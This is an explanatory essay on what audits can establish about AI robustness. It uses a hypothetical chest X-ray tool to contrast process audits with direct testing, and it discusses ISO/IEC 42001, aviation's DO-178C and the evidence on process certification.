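# Verifying the robustness of AI systems: what an audit can and cannot establish about a development team's practice

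## Audits, robustness and the difference between them

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured assessment of an organisation's conduct or product against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways. Auditors have long experience of checking conduct, from company accounts to safety at work, but robustness is a property of software, and establishing it takes technical evidence such as test results or a mathematical proof. Since people use the word "audited" for both kinds of check, a buyer can easily mistake a finding about the developers for one about the software.

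Suppose a company sells a tool that flags disease on chest X-rays. It claims the tool still detects at least 90% of diseased cases when images carry a stated level of noise, which is random variation in pixel brightness of the kind imaging sensors produce. A hospital considering the tool might ask an auditor whether the team tested it on noisy images, as its own written procedure required. The hospital might also ask whether the tool does detect at least 90% of diseased cases at the stated noise level.

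| | The tool meets the 90% claim | The tool falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| **The team ran the required test** | The team followed its procedure and the tool works as claimed. | The procedure required a test but set no pass mark. The team recorded a result of 80% and released the tool. |
| **The team skipped the test** | The training images happened to come from old, noisy scanners, so the tool handles noise anyway. | Nobody looked, and the tool misses cases. |

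All four combinations can occur, so answering one question does not settle the other. The top right combination is the awkward one for the hospital, because the team did everything its procedure required and an auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong. Teams that test may tend to catch their failures, which would make some combinations more likely than others, but that general claim needs its own evidence and would not establish which box this tool belongs in.

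The auditor also cannot fill in the missing answer from general knowledge of X-ray software. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the findings on noise as conflicting, and cites one study in which added noise did not significantly reduce performance at detecting pneumonia. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, report severe damage that varied from model to model. They tested four chest X-ray encoders under noise, changes of brightness and contrast, and two kinds of deliberate attack. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers for a classifier. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.12, caused by an attack. AUROC measures how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

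### The parts of an audit

Writers on AI auditing do not quite agree on what an audit can examine. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can make claims that outsiders can check, defines auditing as a structured process for assessing an organisation's past or present behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. Read strictly, this definition covers the X-ray team's conduct but not the tool's detection rate, although the report also lists a system's guaranteed level of privacy protection among the things an auditor could examine. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) explicitly includes both conduct and system properties. It defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's "actions or properties" and communicating the results to those concerned. This wider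 definition fits current usage better, but it means that two people can each audit the same product and learn entirely different things.

What they learn depends on how they define each part of the audit. Every audit has a subject, which in the X-ray case might be the development team or a particular version of the tool. The audit criteria, the standards against which the auditor judges the evidence, would be the company's testing procedure for the team or the 90% figure for the tool. The evidence also depends on the subject. Records of test runs and interviews with engineers are process evidence, which shows how people built and tested the system, while measured detection rates on noisy images are direct evidence about the system itself. The auditor needs enough independence from the people whose work is at stake to report bad news. The audit ends with a conclusion, which has its own scope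 and limits. An audit goes wrong when someone changes one part without adjusting the others, for instance by examining a team's records against the team's procedure and then concluding that the tool is robust.

An audit involves more than testing. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests, which produce observations of behaviour under particular conditions, from audits, which require a judgement on whether the evidence is adequate for the stated objective. For example, running a company's AI tool on 1,000 noisy X-rays and counting the cases it flags is a test. An auditor must also decide whether 1,000 images from one hospital can support what the company tells its customers.

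An evaluation usually combines several tests to describe how a system performs, and it need not set a pass mark or judge anyone. The study by Mansur and colleagues is an evaluation in this sense, since they compare four encoders without judging whether any is fit for sale. Technical verification establishes, through tests or a proof, that a system has a stated property. The narrower term "formal verification" is best kept for mathematical proof, which is how *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* uses it.

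Certification is a formal statement, normally from a recognised body, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Mökander and colleagues note that it is typically based on an external audit, but many audits produce no certificate, only a private report to management that lists what is wrong.

### Who carries out the audit, and at which level

Internal auditors work for the organisation they audit, while third-party (or external) auditors come from outside it. Mökander and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Internal auditors can see how the company works, but they are more likely to collude with the people they examine, and managers may ignore recommendations that threaten the business. Third-party auditors can correct for flattering self-reports, but they often have limited access to the company's internal processes.

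Outsiders also have trouble using an internal audit, however honest it is. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that external stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them differently and rarely share the results. The X-ray company's own auditor might well find the 80% result in the test logs, but the hospital would probably never hear of it. A third-party auditor could tell the hospital, provided the company handed over the logs. However, an external audit done only after hospitals have started using the tool may come too late to prevent some of the harm.

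"Auditing the AI" can mean examining several things. Mökander and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. They designed this scheme for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Typically, one company trains such a model and many others build products on it.

- A governance audit examines the company that develops the model: its procedures, its quality management, who answers for what. The auditor also establishes a documentary trail of how the company designed, trained and tested the model.
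- A model audit examines the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest looking at performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, at the least.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model, checking that its intended function is legal and ethical and following its effects over time.

"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" classifies governance audits as process-oriented, and model and application audits as performance-oriented. It argues that the layers give real assurance only in combination, with the findings at one level feeding into the next. It places robustness under model audits, not governance audits, and so treats it as a question of performance.

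The layers fit the X-ray tool if we suppose that the company built it on another laboratory's encoder. A model auditor would then test the encoder, and an application auditor would test the finished tool. But the governance audit in the original scheme covers the laboratory that trained the model, not the company, and the hospital wants to know about the company's testing procedure. Mökander and colleagues consider process audits of downstream developers too, but leave them out because they judged them difficult to implement when so many scattered firms build on the same models. That difficulty hardly applies to one company selling one medical tool.

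An AI system can pass an audit at the model layer and still fail one at the application layer. Mansur and colleagues kept each encoder fixed and changed only the small trained layers on top of it. Training those layers on both clean and altered images improved AUROC on altered images for most of the models, by as much as 0.10. They also tested a design that maps image features to a fixed set of learned patterns. When this design was trained only on clean images, its performance fell under distortion with all four encoders. Auditing an encoder alone therefore cannot establish whether the finished product is robust.

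### What a robustness claim has to contain

People call a coffee machine robust and leave it at that. For an auditor this is useless, because it gives no indication of what should stay the same or what is supposed to change. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, two philosophers of science, define robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable. The modifier is the thing that varies. The domain is the range of variation under consideration, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target one is prepared to accept. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

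d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where D is the domain, α is the tolerance and d measures how far the target has moved. The expression do(M = m) stands for setting the modifier to the value m by intervention, as when a tester adds noise to a clean X-ray instead of waiting for a noisy one to turn up.

In an audit, these parts are written as a robustness claim, which specifies the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. The acceptance criterion is the measured level the system must reach to meet the claim. Here, the company claims that the version of the tool now on sale flags at least 90% of diseased cases on chest X-rays with noise up to the stated level.

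| Part of the claim | For the X-ray tool | Term in Freiesleben and Grote |
|---|---|---|
| System | The version now on sale | No separate term |
| Behaviour | Flagging diseased cases, measured as the share flagged | Target |
| Conditions | Noise in the image, up to the stated level | Modifier (noise) and domain (up to that level) |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 90% flagged | Tolerance |

The tolerance in the last row doesn't quite match the company's promise, because a tolerance is a permitted change and the company promises a minimum detection rate. If the tool detects 95% of diseased cases on clean images, a minimum of 90% permits a drop of five percentage points. A tool that detected 60% on both clean and noisy images would be perfectly stable, but no hospital should want it. Freiesleben and Grote address this by treating good performance under training conditions as a precondition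 for robustness. It is safer to state the minimum in the robustness claim itself.

Even then, a bad tool can satisfy the claim. A tool that flagged every image would detect 100% of diseased cases at any level of noise, so the claim should also include a limit on false alarms. How strict the numbers should be depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less change in the behaviour of a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

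Naming the system matters because developers change it. Freiesleben and Grote separate testing robustness, where the model is fixed, from improving it, where developers retrain the model or change its design. If the X-ray team responds to a bad result by retraining on noisy images, it may well have a better tool, but the claim is now about a different model, which the old measurements don't describe.

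### Natural changes and deliberate manipulation

Some changes in the input arise in ordinary use, as when sensors add noise, a hospital buys a new scanner or the patients get older. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its developers worked with. Hornischer (2026) gives the example of a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many. Freiesleben and Grote show that the consequences can be large. They describe a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinic staff had taken them in poor light.

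Other changes come from someone who wants the system to fail. An attacker can alter a photograph of a harmless mole with noise too faint for a human to see, and a model will classify the mole as malignant with high confidence. A claim about robustness to attack therefore needs a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Mansur and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who can send images to the system and read its outputs but cannot see inside it.

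A tool that handles a lot of random noise may still fail on a little malicious noise, because an attacker searches for a damaging pattern instead of adding noise at random. In one of the two methods that Mansur and colleagues used, the attacker makes a small random change to the image, checks whether the model's internal description of the image has moved further from the original, uses the result to estimate which direction does the most damage, and repeats. A tester who adds random noise to a thousand X-rays learns how the tool performs on typical noise, but may never hit the unusual pattern that the attacker is looking for.

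Passing a test against attack also does not establish robustness to natural changes. Such tests usually cap the size of the change, and an ordinary difference in exposure between two scanners can alter every pixel by more than the cap. Natural changes also differ from one another. Noise adds a separate random amount to each pixel, a brightness shift multiplies all pixels by one factor, and a contrast shift stretches or squeezes them around the image's average. Owotogbe and colleagues state that, in general, evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. For the X-ray company, a flawless result on noise supports the claim about noise, but does not show a hospital whether the system can handle unusually dark images or tampering.

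People also confuse robustness with accuracy, security and safety. Accuracy is how often the tool's outputs are correct on a given set of images, and a tool that is highly accurate on clean images may be much less accurate on noisy ones. Security is protection against attackers, so it overlaps with robustness to manipulated images but also includes keeping patient records from leaking. Safety concerns whether using the tool contributes to harm, and a tool that meets its 90% claim at every stated noise level could still be unsafe if radiologists stopped looking at the X-rays it does not flag.

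## What an audit of a team's process can establish

A hospital that wants to know whether the X-ray company tests its tool properly can ask for a process audit, which examines whether a team had suitable procedures and followed them. The auditor settles the criteria, judges the design of the procedures, checks whether people followed them, and writes a conclusion limited to what the evidence supports. Most of this method comes from financial auditing and carries over to AI with little change.

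### Settling the criteria

The criteria for a process audit have to be things that a team can clearly meet or miss. "We test robustness thoroughly before release" is no use, because two auditors could read the same files and disagree about what counts as thorough. The X-ray company would do better with a procedure like this:

Before each release, a tester who did not train the model runs the noise test on the version due for release and records the detection rate. The head of quality reads the result and either signs the release or refuses it.

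Here the auditor can look for a tester's name, a version number, a recorded rate and a signature.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to turn a loose policy into criteria of this sort. It covers voluntary outside reviews of whether the developers of the most capable AI models follow their own safety policies. The least demanding option is to use the policy as it stands. A reviewer can also turn it into a list of controls (measures that limit a risk, such as the head of quality's signature) and check each one, or into a list of processes and grade how mature each one is.

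### Design and operation

A control is suitably designed if it would achieve its purpose when people carry it out as written. It operates effectively if people carried it out that way throughout the audit period. It makes sense to assess the design first, because there is little point in counting how often a team performed a useless check.

The X-ray company's procedure has a design flaw, since it still sets no pass mark for the head of quality to apply. An auditor can spot this without knowing radiology by asking what happens after a bad result. The auditor needs technical knowledge, or guidance from someone who has it, to notice other flaws, such as test noise that looks nothing like the noise from a real scanner, or a test set with too few diseased cases to tell 90% from 80%.

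Some process audits do not assess the design of the process. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its policy, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the policy and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. A hospital would learn nothing about the missing pass mark from a clean compliance report on the X-ray company.

The auditor uses records, interviews and observation to find out whether people followed the procedure. Suppose she picks version 4.2 of the tool. She finds the log of the noise test, checks that the version number matches, reads the recorded rate, finds the signature, and compares its date with the day hospitals received the update. These records form an audit trail, which lets an outsider reconstruct who did what and when.

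US medical device manufacturers already have to keep such a trail, called a "design history file", which documents requirements, reviews, tests and changes at every stage of development (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*). The X-ray company would probably have one if it sold its tool in the US as a medical device. AI developers in other fields tend to work in quick iterations and document much less, which makes their work harder to audit.

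Interviews can fill gaps in the paperwork. The auditor might ask a tester what she does when the tool performs badly on noisy images, then compare her answer with the written procedure. Watching her run the test establishes that she knows how to do it, but not that she did it before the audit.

### Checking a sample of release records

Auditors rarely have time to read every record. Suppose the X-ray company has made 2,000 releases, counting small updates and adjustments for particular hospitals' scanners. The auditor draws 60 of the release records at random. She has decided beforehand what counts as a deviation: no test run, a test on the wrong version, no signature, or no record at all. She finds no deviations.

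Let p be the share of all releases with a deviation. The chance that one randomly drawn release is free of deviations is 1 − p, and the chance that all 60 are is (1 − p)^60. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.951

p ≈ 0.049

She can therefore state with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below about 4.9%. The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the true rate were 4.9% or higher, a random sample of 60 would contain no deviations at most one time in twenty. The formula assumes an unlimited pool of records. For a pool of 2,000, the upper limit is slightly lower, so 4.9% is slightly cautious.

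One deviation among the 60 records would raise the limit to about 7.7%. To get the limit below 1%, the auditor would need 299 records with no deviation. These figures require a random draw, so they don't hold if the company chooses which records to hand over.

The 4.9% is a rate of skipped steps, not of wrong diagnoses. The sample would contain no deviations even if all 60 records showed a detection rate of 80%, as long as each was correctly logged and signed.

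The sample also gives little information about any particular release. A deviation rate just under 4.9% would mean almost 100 faulty releases out of 2,000, and one of them might be the version the hospital is about to buy. A random draw of 60 has a 3% chance of including that version. The auditor should select that version's record deliberately and report on it separately.

### Wording the conclusion

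Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence the evidence justifies in a conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the company ran its noise test before release, in all material respects, as its procedure required." The word "material" allows exceptions too few or too minor to matter to the reader. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and reading documents, and words the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the company failed to run its noise test."

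The negative version can reassure a hospital manager just as much, although an auditor could honestly write it after looking at very little. Homewood and colleagues call their proposal a "review" partly because audits tend to be more formal and offer a higher level of assurance. A buyer who reads "independently reviewed" in a brochure should find out how much work the reviewer did.

The sample of 60 supports a positive opinion only if the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of up to 4.9%. She should set the tolerable rate before drawing the sample, and may well want a lower one if the procedure exists to stop dangerous versions from reaching patients.

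### What an auditor can check about robustness work

A process auditor can learn a good deal about how a team handles robustness without ever running the tool.

| Question | Evidence for the X-ray tool | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team identify the risks? | A dated list that includes noise, poor exposure and new scanners | The team copied the list from another product |
| Who chose the tests? | A test plan with an author and a date earlier than the results | The people who trained the model chose the tests after seeing the results |
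| Did the team run the tests before release? | Machine logs with times and version numbers | The logs belong to an older version |
| Did the team record failures and act on them? | Failed runs, each with a decision and a retest | Hundreds of test runs and not one failure |
| Who could block the release? | A named person who does not answer to the sales department, and a case in which they refused | The person with the power to refuse learned of the result after the launch |

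The warning signs do not prove misconduct. A team with hundreds of successful runs may have an excellent tool or may have deleted the bad runs, and the auditor has to look further to find out which.

The power to block a release matters because without it a failed test may have no consequences. Homewood and colleagues set out options for a developer whose reviewer finds that it has broken its own policy. It can carry on as planned, or delay certain actions until it complies in either the key areas or every area. Even their most comprehensive package requires compliance only in the key areas. If the X-ray company took this approach, the auditor would need to check that noise testing was one of the key areas.

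### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues describe a complete procedure for a company's internal auditors, who work alongside the developers before launch. It has five stages, each of which produces a set of documents. They illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one that wants software to screen for child abuse and another that wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth.

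1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it should satisfy. The product team supplies its requirements, and the auditors write an ethical review and an assessment of the social impact. They hardly touch the software at this point.
2. Mapping. The auditors record who built what, interview the engineers and read the existing design history. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic search for the ways a product could fail. For the child abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could end in a child's death. The smile detector could exclude people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people.
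3. Artifact collection. The auditors use a checklist to see whether the documents that should exist do exist. These include a "model card", which describes how a model performs and what it is for, and a "datasheet" on the training data. The datasheet for the smile detector would show that 77.8% of the people in its photographs were 45 or younger.
4. Testing. The auditors try to make the system fail, using inputs based on the failures they listed earlier. They rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
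5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the original principles and agree a plan for repairs with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, and might cancel the child abuse tool. A final report summarises a history file that holds all the documents.

Raji and colleagues' framework goes beyond a process audit because its testing stage produces direct evidence about the system, while the first three stages produce mainly evidence about the process. They wrote it to check systems against ethical principles, but an X-ray company could adapt it by adding noise to the list of possible failures and testing its tool on noisy images.

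The auditors would then need to know what result is good enough. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask what the threshold for acceptable performance is, but they don't give one. They note that safety engineers usually set a maximum tolerable level of risk, and suggest that people working on AI ethics could develop something similar. The X-ray company has at least published a figure of 90%. Without such a figure, an auditor could complete all five stages and still be unable to say whether the product passed.

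Both of the consultancy's clients are fictional, so the examples show how the documents fit together but provide no evidence that the procedure catches bad products in practice.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

An outside body can also certify a company's whole system for managing AI, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which it handles the AI it builds or uses. The requirements come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), an international standard better known as ISO/IEC 42001. The company decides which of its activities the system covers. Senior managers adopt an AI policy, and the company sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses its risks against these criteria, chooses controls, and compares them with a reference list in the standard. It must then produce a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies including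 or excluding each one. Designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

The standard's introduction says it "avoids specific guidance on management processes", which leaves the company a lot of freedom. The clauses on risk set no limit on how many diseased cases an X-ray tool may miss. The controls do include testing. A comparison table from NIST, the US standards institute, links an item on verification and validation to the practices that make AI testing possible. *AI system verification and validation*, a paraphrase by the compliance vendor Cyberday, describes the control as a duty to document the procedures and specify how and when to use them. On this reading, a certification auditor would check that the X-ray company had defined its noise test and run it on schedule, but the company would still choose the test.

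ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets rules for the certifiers themselves. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for management-system certifiers, covering the competence of auditors, conflicts of interest, the time an audit should take, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Certification is voluntary. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making AI applications accountable, describes the evidence on adoption as thin.

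If the X-ray company holds a certificate, the hospital can infer that an outside auditor found a working system for identifying and treating AI risks, though it should check that the certificate covers the department that makes the X-ray tool. It cannot infer that the tool detects 90% of diseased cases on noisy images. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states explicitly that such a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) calls ISO/IEC 42001 a management-system standard, not a technical specification for individual systems. It contrasts the standard with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which assessors use to examine the technical properties of one system at a time.

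The rules for certifiers fit this reading. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a company that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product must use separate standards. A product certifier may use the management-system certificate as one input, to avoid repeating work.

Even as a finding about management, "conforms" can cover a wide range of practice. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) broke the standard's main clauses into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented operator of an autonomous fleet. For each question, they recorded whether the operator conformed and scored the underlying practice on five scales, including how consistently staff applied it and how well the operator monitored it. The operator conformed on 89.9% of the audit entries, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries were rated high assurance. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions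 of high assurance.

The operator is fictional, so these percentages are not estimates for real companies. They illustrate how an organisation can meet a requirement with a practice that is written down but weakly monitored or unevenly applied. The extra scores come from audit evidence about management, so even a high score would not measure how the fleet behaves on the road.

### Missing records, staged records and poor procedures

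A process audit depends on records, and AI developers often keep poor ones. Verma and colleagues report that people in the industry tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because developers move quickly and work on several projects at once. Raji and colleagues found that auditors can't avoid this problem and may have to make the team write missing documents afterward or help write them. These documents are useful for the next audit, but a test report written in June is weak evidence that anyone ran the test in March. The auditor should label such documents with the date they were actually written and treat them as recollections.

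A missing record is also ambiguous, because the tester may have skipped the noise test or may have run it and forgotten to save the log. Surve and colleagues mark a requirement "not assessed" when the evidence is insufficient, and warn against concluding that the practice did not exist. For the sample of 60, the auditor can still count a missing log as a deviation, because the procedure required the tester to record the result. The auditor should then describe it as a failure to keep a record, not as proof that the tester skipped the test.

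Staged records are worse, because they look like good evidence. If someone at the X-ray company filled in all 2,000 forms the week before the audit, a random sample would show no problems and the calculation would still give 4.9%. Random sampling protects against biased selection but can't prevent forgery. The auditor's best defence is to compare records that different people or machines created, because forging all of them consistently is much harder than filling in a form. A signed form should agree with the test server's log, the software's change history and the date hospitals received the update.

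People also behave differently around auditors. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees improved their performance when they expected an audit. This is welcome if it lasts, but an announced visit may make ordinary practice look better than it is. Staff may censor themselves in interviews, although some tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Private interviews with junior testers may therefore be more informative than a meeting with the head of quality.

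The hardest problem for an auditor is a procedure that everyone follows but that does not work. In October 2023, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Surve and colleagues attribute this partly to control software that responded unsafely to a situation its designers had not anticipated. An auditor can check that a team tested for every risk on its list, but sampling the team's records will not reveal a risk that nobody thought to write down.

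Auditors can learn a little more by phrasing their questions well. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no checklists, which encourage box-ticking, and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assess risks. The X-ray team will say yes if asked "Did you test the tool on noisy images?" Asking "How did you choose the noise level?" might reveal that a developer picked a number that seemed reasonable and never compared it with images from a real scanner. The auditor still has to know enough about scanners to recognise this as a bad answer.

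## Whether a good process is evidence of a robust system

Suppose the auditor finds that the X-ray company has a sensible procedure and follows it. The hospital's head of radiology might reasonably conclude that the tool is probably robust. Her reasoning runs like this:

1. This team followed procedure P.
2. Teams that follow procedure P usually produce robust systems.
3. So this system is probably robust.

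The process audit supports only the first line. The second is a claim about teams in general, so checking it requires records from many teams, not just one company's files, that show which teams followed P and whose systems turned out to be robust.

The second line, that teams that follow P usually produce robust systems, is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that they do so more often than teams that don't follow P. Most engineers would accept the weaker claim, and it is probably true of many procedures. But if following P raises the share of robust tools from 10% to 39%, the weaker claim is true and most tools from teams that follow P still aren't robust, so the hospital needs the stronger claim.

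The conclusion also holds only while nobody knows anything more specific about the tool. If the auditor finds a detection rate of 80% in the test log, it no longer matters how well such teams usually do.

### Why the inference works in a factory

For about a century, manufacturers have treated a good production process as evidence of good products. A bolt factory tests a few bolts from each batch. If those are sound, the managers infer that the production line is working properly, and therefore that the untested bolts are sound too.

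The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains why this reasoning carries over badly from manufacturing to software. A production line makes many identical items, but software engineers rarely build the same thing twice, so evidence about one system rarely bears on another. Physical things also tend to behave smoothly. A shelf that holds 10 kilograms and 30 kilograms will hold 20, but a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them.

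The X-ray company sells identical copies of its tool, so every copy has the same flaws, and the hospital still doesn't know whether the team's procedure produced a good version. The committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability. It added that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

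### Certifying software by process or by product

Regulators have nevertheless relied heavily on process for decades, most visibly in aviation. An industry committee published the standard DO-178 in 1982, and its 2011 revision is DO-178C. Developers classify each piece of aircraft software by what would happen if it failed, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on the aircraft's operation). They must meet more objectives at higher levels, from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A. The objectives cover such things as plans, reviews, tests and the links between requirements and code, but none requires developers to measure the software's failure rate.

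One Level A objective concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a program deploys an air brake if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

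Other industries have similar ladders, often called safety integrity levels. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, observe that developers show their software is fit for use mainly by appealing to such standards, supported by test results and other evidence. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked how much evidence could be found that risk varies with the level. This link between level and risk is the radiologist's second premise again. If it holds, software built to a high level should be less likely to contribute to an accident than similar software built to a lower one.

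McDermid favoured evidence about the product itself. The National Research Council committee agreed and called its approach "goal-based". For example, the developers of a radiotherapy machine would claim that the beam never exceeds a certain intensity. They would support the claim with a mechanical interlock that limits the beam and extensive tests showing that the interlock works. This kind of structured argument from evidence to a claim is called an assurance case. The committee warned that under a process-based standard, companies can fall into following the prescribed steps and then declaring their software dependable without any direct evidence.

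Product evidence is also difficult to assess, because judging an argument takes much more expertise than checking a list, and two experts may judge the same argument differently. Evaluators can disagree about process standards too. The committee reported that DO-178B, the 1992 version, was so imprecise that one evaluator might be satisfied with a checklist while another documented numerous deficiencies. Extra guidance and training made the results more consistent, but also made the approach more prescriptive. McDermid himself concluded that neither process nor product evidence could readily show that developers had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

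### Why aviation could not simply test

The obvious alternative to auditing the process is to run the software and count the failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long that would take. Both worked at NASA, and they considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the mean time to failure is

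μ = 10 / (−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

With n copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is μ/n.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give a very poor estimate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. They fitted a trend to data from an experimental program and calculated that reaching the target would mean removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

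The aviation standard also treats statistical estimates with caution. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Holloway (2013) noted that DO-178C had dropped a sentence from the 1992 version's passage on software reliability models, which one could read as showing even less confidence in them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose an assessor starts with no useful information about a system and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. In their model, the chance that it survives another s hours is

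t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a thousand faultless hours give only even odds of another thousand. If the assessor wants even odds of a million faultless hours after testing for a thousand, she must have believed before the test that the system had even odds of lasting 999,000 hours. Almost all of her confidence would come from evidence other than the test, and the evidence usually cited is the quality of the development process.

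This is a good reason for aviation to care about process, but it does not justify offering process evidence for the X-ray tool, because the claim made for it could be tested in an afternoon. The company promises to detect 90% of diseased cases, and a few hundred diseased X-rays with the right level of noise would usually be enough to tell a 90% tool from an 80% one. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and run quickly in testing. In their calculation, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second.

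### What the record shows

Aviation provides the best evidence that process certification works. The National Research Council committee described the record of avionics software as excellent, with remarkably few failures, and reported that many people in the field credit DO-178B. But the committee suggested that culture could also explain the record. People who write flight software know that many lives depend on it, and they tend to develop a culture of working cautiously and welcoming criticism. If that culture is the main reason for the record, another industry could copy the procedure exactly and get a much worse result.

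A more direct test is to compare software certified at different levels. The committee cited a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney, who found no discernible difference between Level A and Level B software in the anomalies that remained, which included many serious safety-related defects. Since the main difference between the two levels is the MC/DC requirement, the committee inferred that MC/DC did little to find such defects, at least as developers had applied it to the software studied. In a separate survey, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did.

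The comparison may be weaker than it looks. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, another mailing-list discussion, Daniels (2019) criticised an article by German on the software of the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. The article appears to draw on the same work. Daniels, who had helped to analyse that code, wrote that schedule pressure forced the analysts to examine it before anyone had tested it, so their results could not show whether DO-178B verification worked. They had also reported every defect, from contributors to hazardous failures to spelling mistakes in the documentation. In his view, the worst program in the article would never have passed the DO-178B process.

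Roderick Chapman replied in *Thorough Test Suite?* by asking whether the untested code included the Level A and Level B systems that German had compared. If it did, the comparison is no evidence about the effect of MC/DC, because the developers had not yet done the testing. Otherwise, the original finding could still hold. Either way, a dispute about one aircraft is weak evidence for a general rule about process and product.

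The record in computer security is less favorable. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, accredited laboratories evaluate software products at seven levels of assurance. The National Research Council committee found no evidence that evaluated products had fewer vulnerabilities than others. The evaluation of Microsoft's Windows 2000 cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. Windows Server 2003, its successor, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities in use before it had been evaluated under the scheme.

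Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, which the evaluation hardly examined. During development, its engineers had modelled possible attacks and used tools that search code for errors without running it. These are also process steps, so the case suggests that some practices improve security and that the evaluation was checking others. This is only one company's experience, though, and a member of the committee had taken part in the work at Microsoft.

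### When the audit examines the controls

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditing spread through British public life, from hospitals to universities, and explained how an inspection can stop examining what it is meant to protect. Auditors cannot watch everything a large organisation does, so they examine its internal systems of control instead, which Power called the "control of control". A hospital auditor, for instance, might check that the hospital has a system for reviewing the quality of treatment and never look at the treatment.

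Power argued that organisations respond to audits by making themselves auditable. They create records, indicators and procedures that an auditor can inspect, and these can reassure the public whether or not the underlying work improves. Sometimes a compliance office handles the audit while everyone else carries on as before. In other organisations, the audit changes the work itself, as staff start to value what auditors can count.

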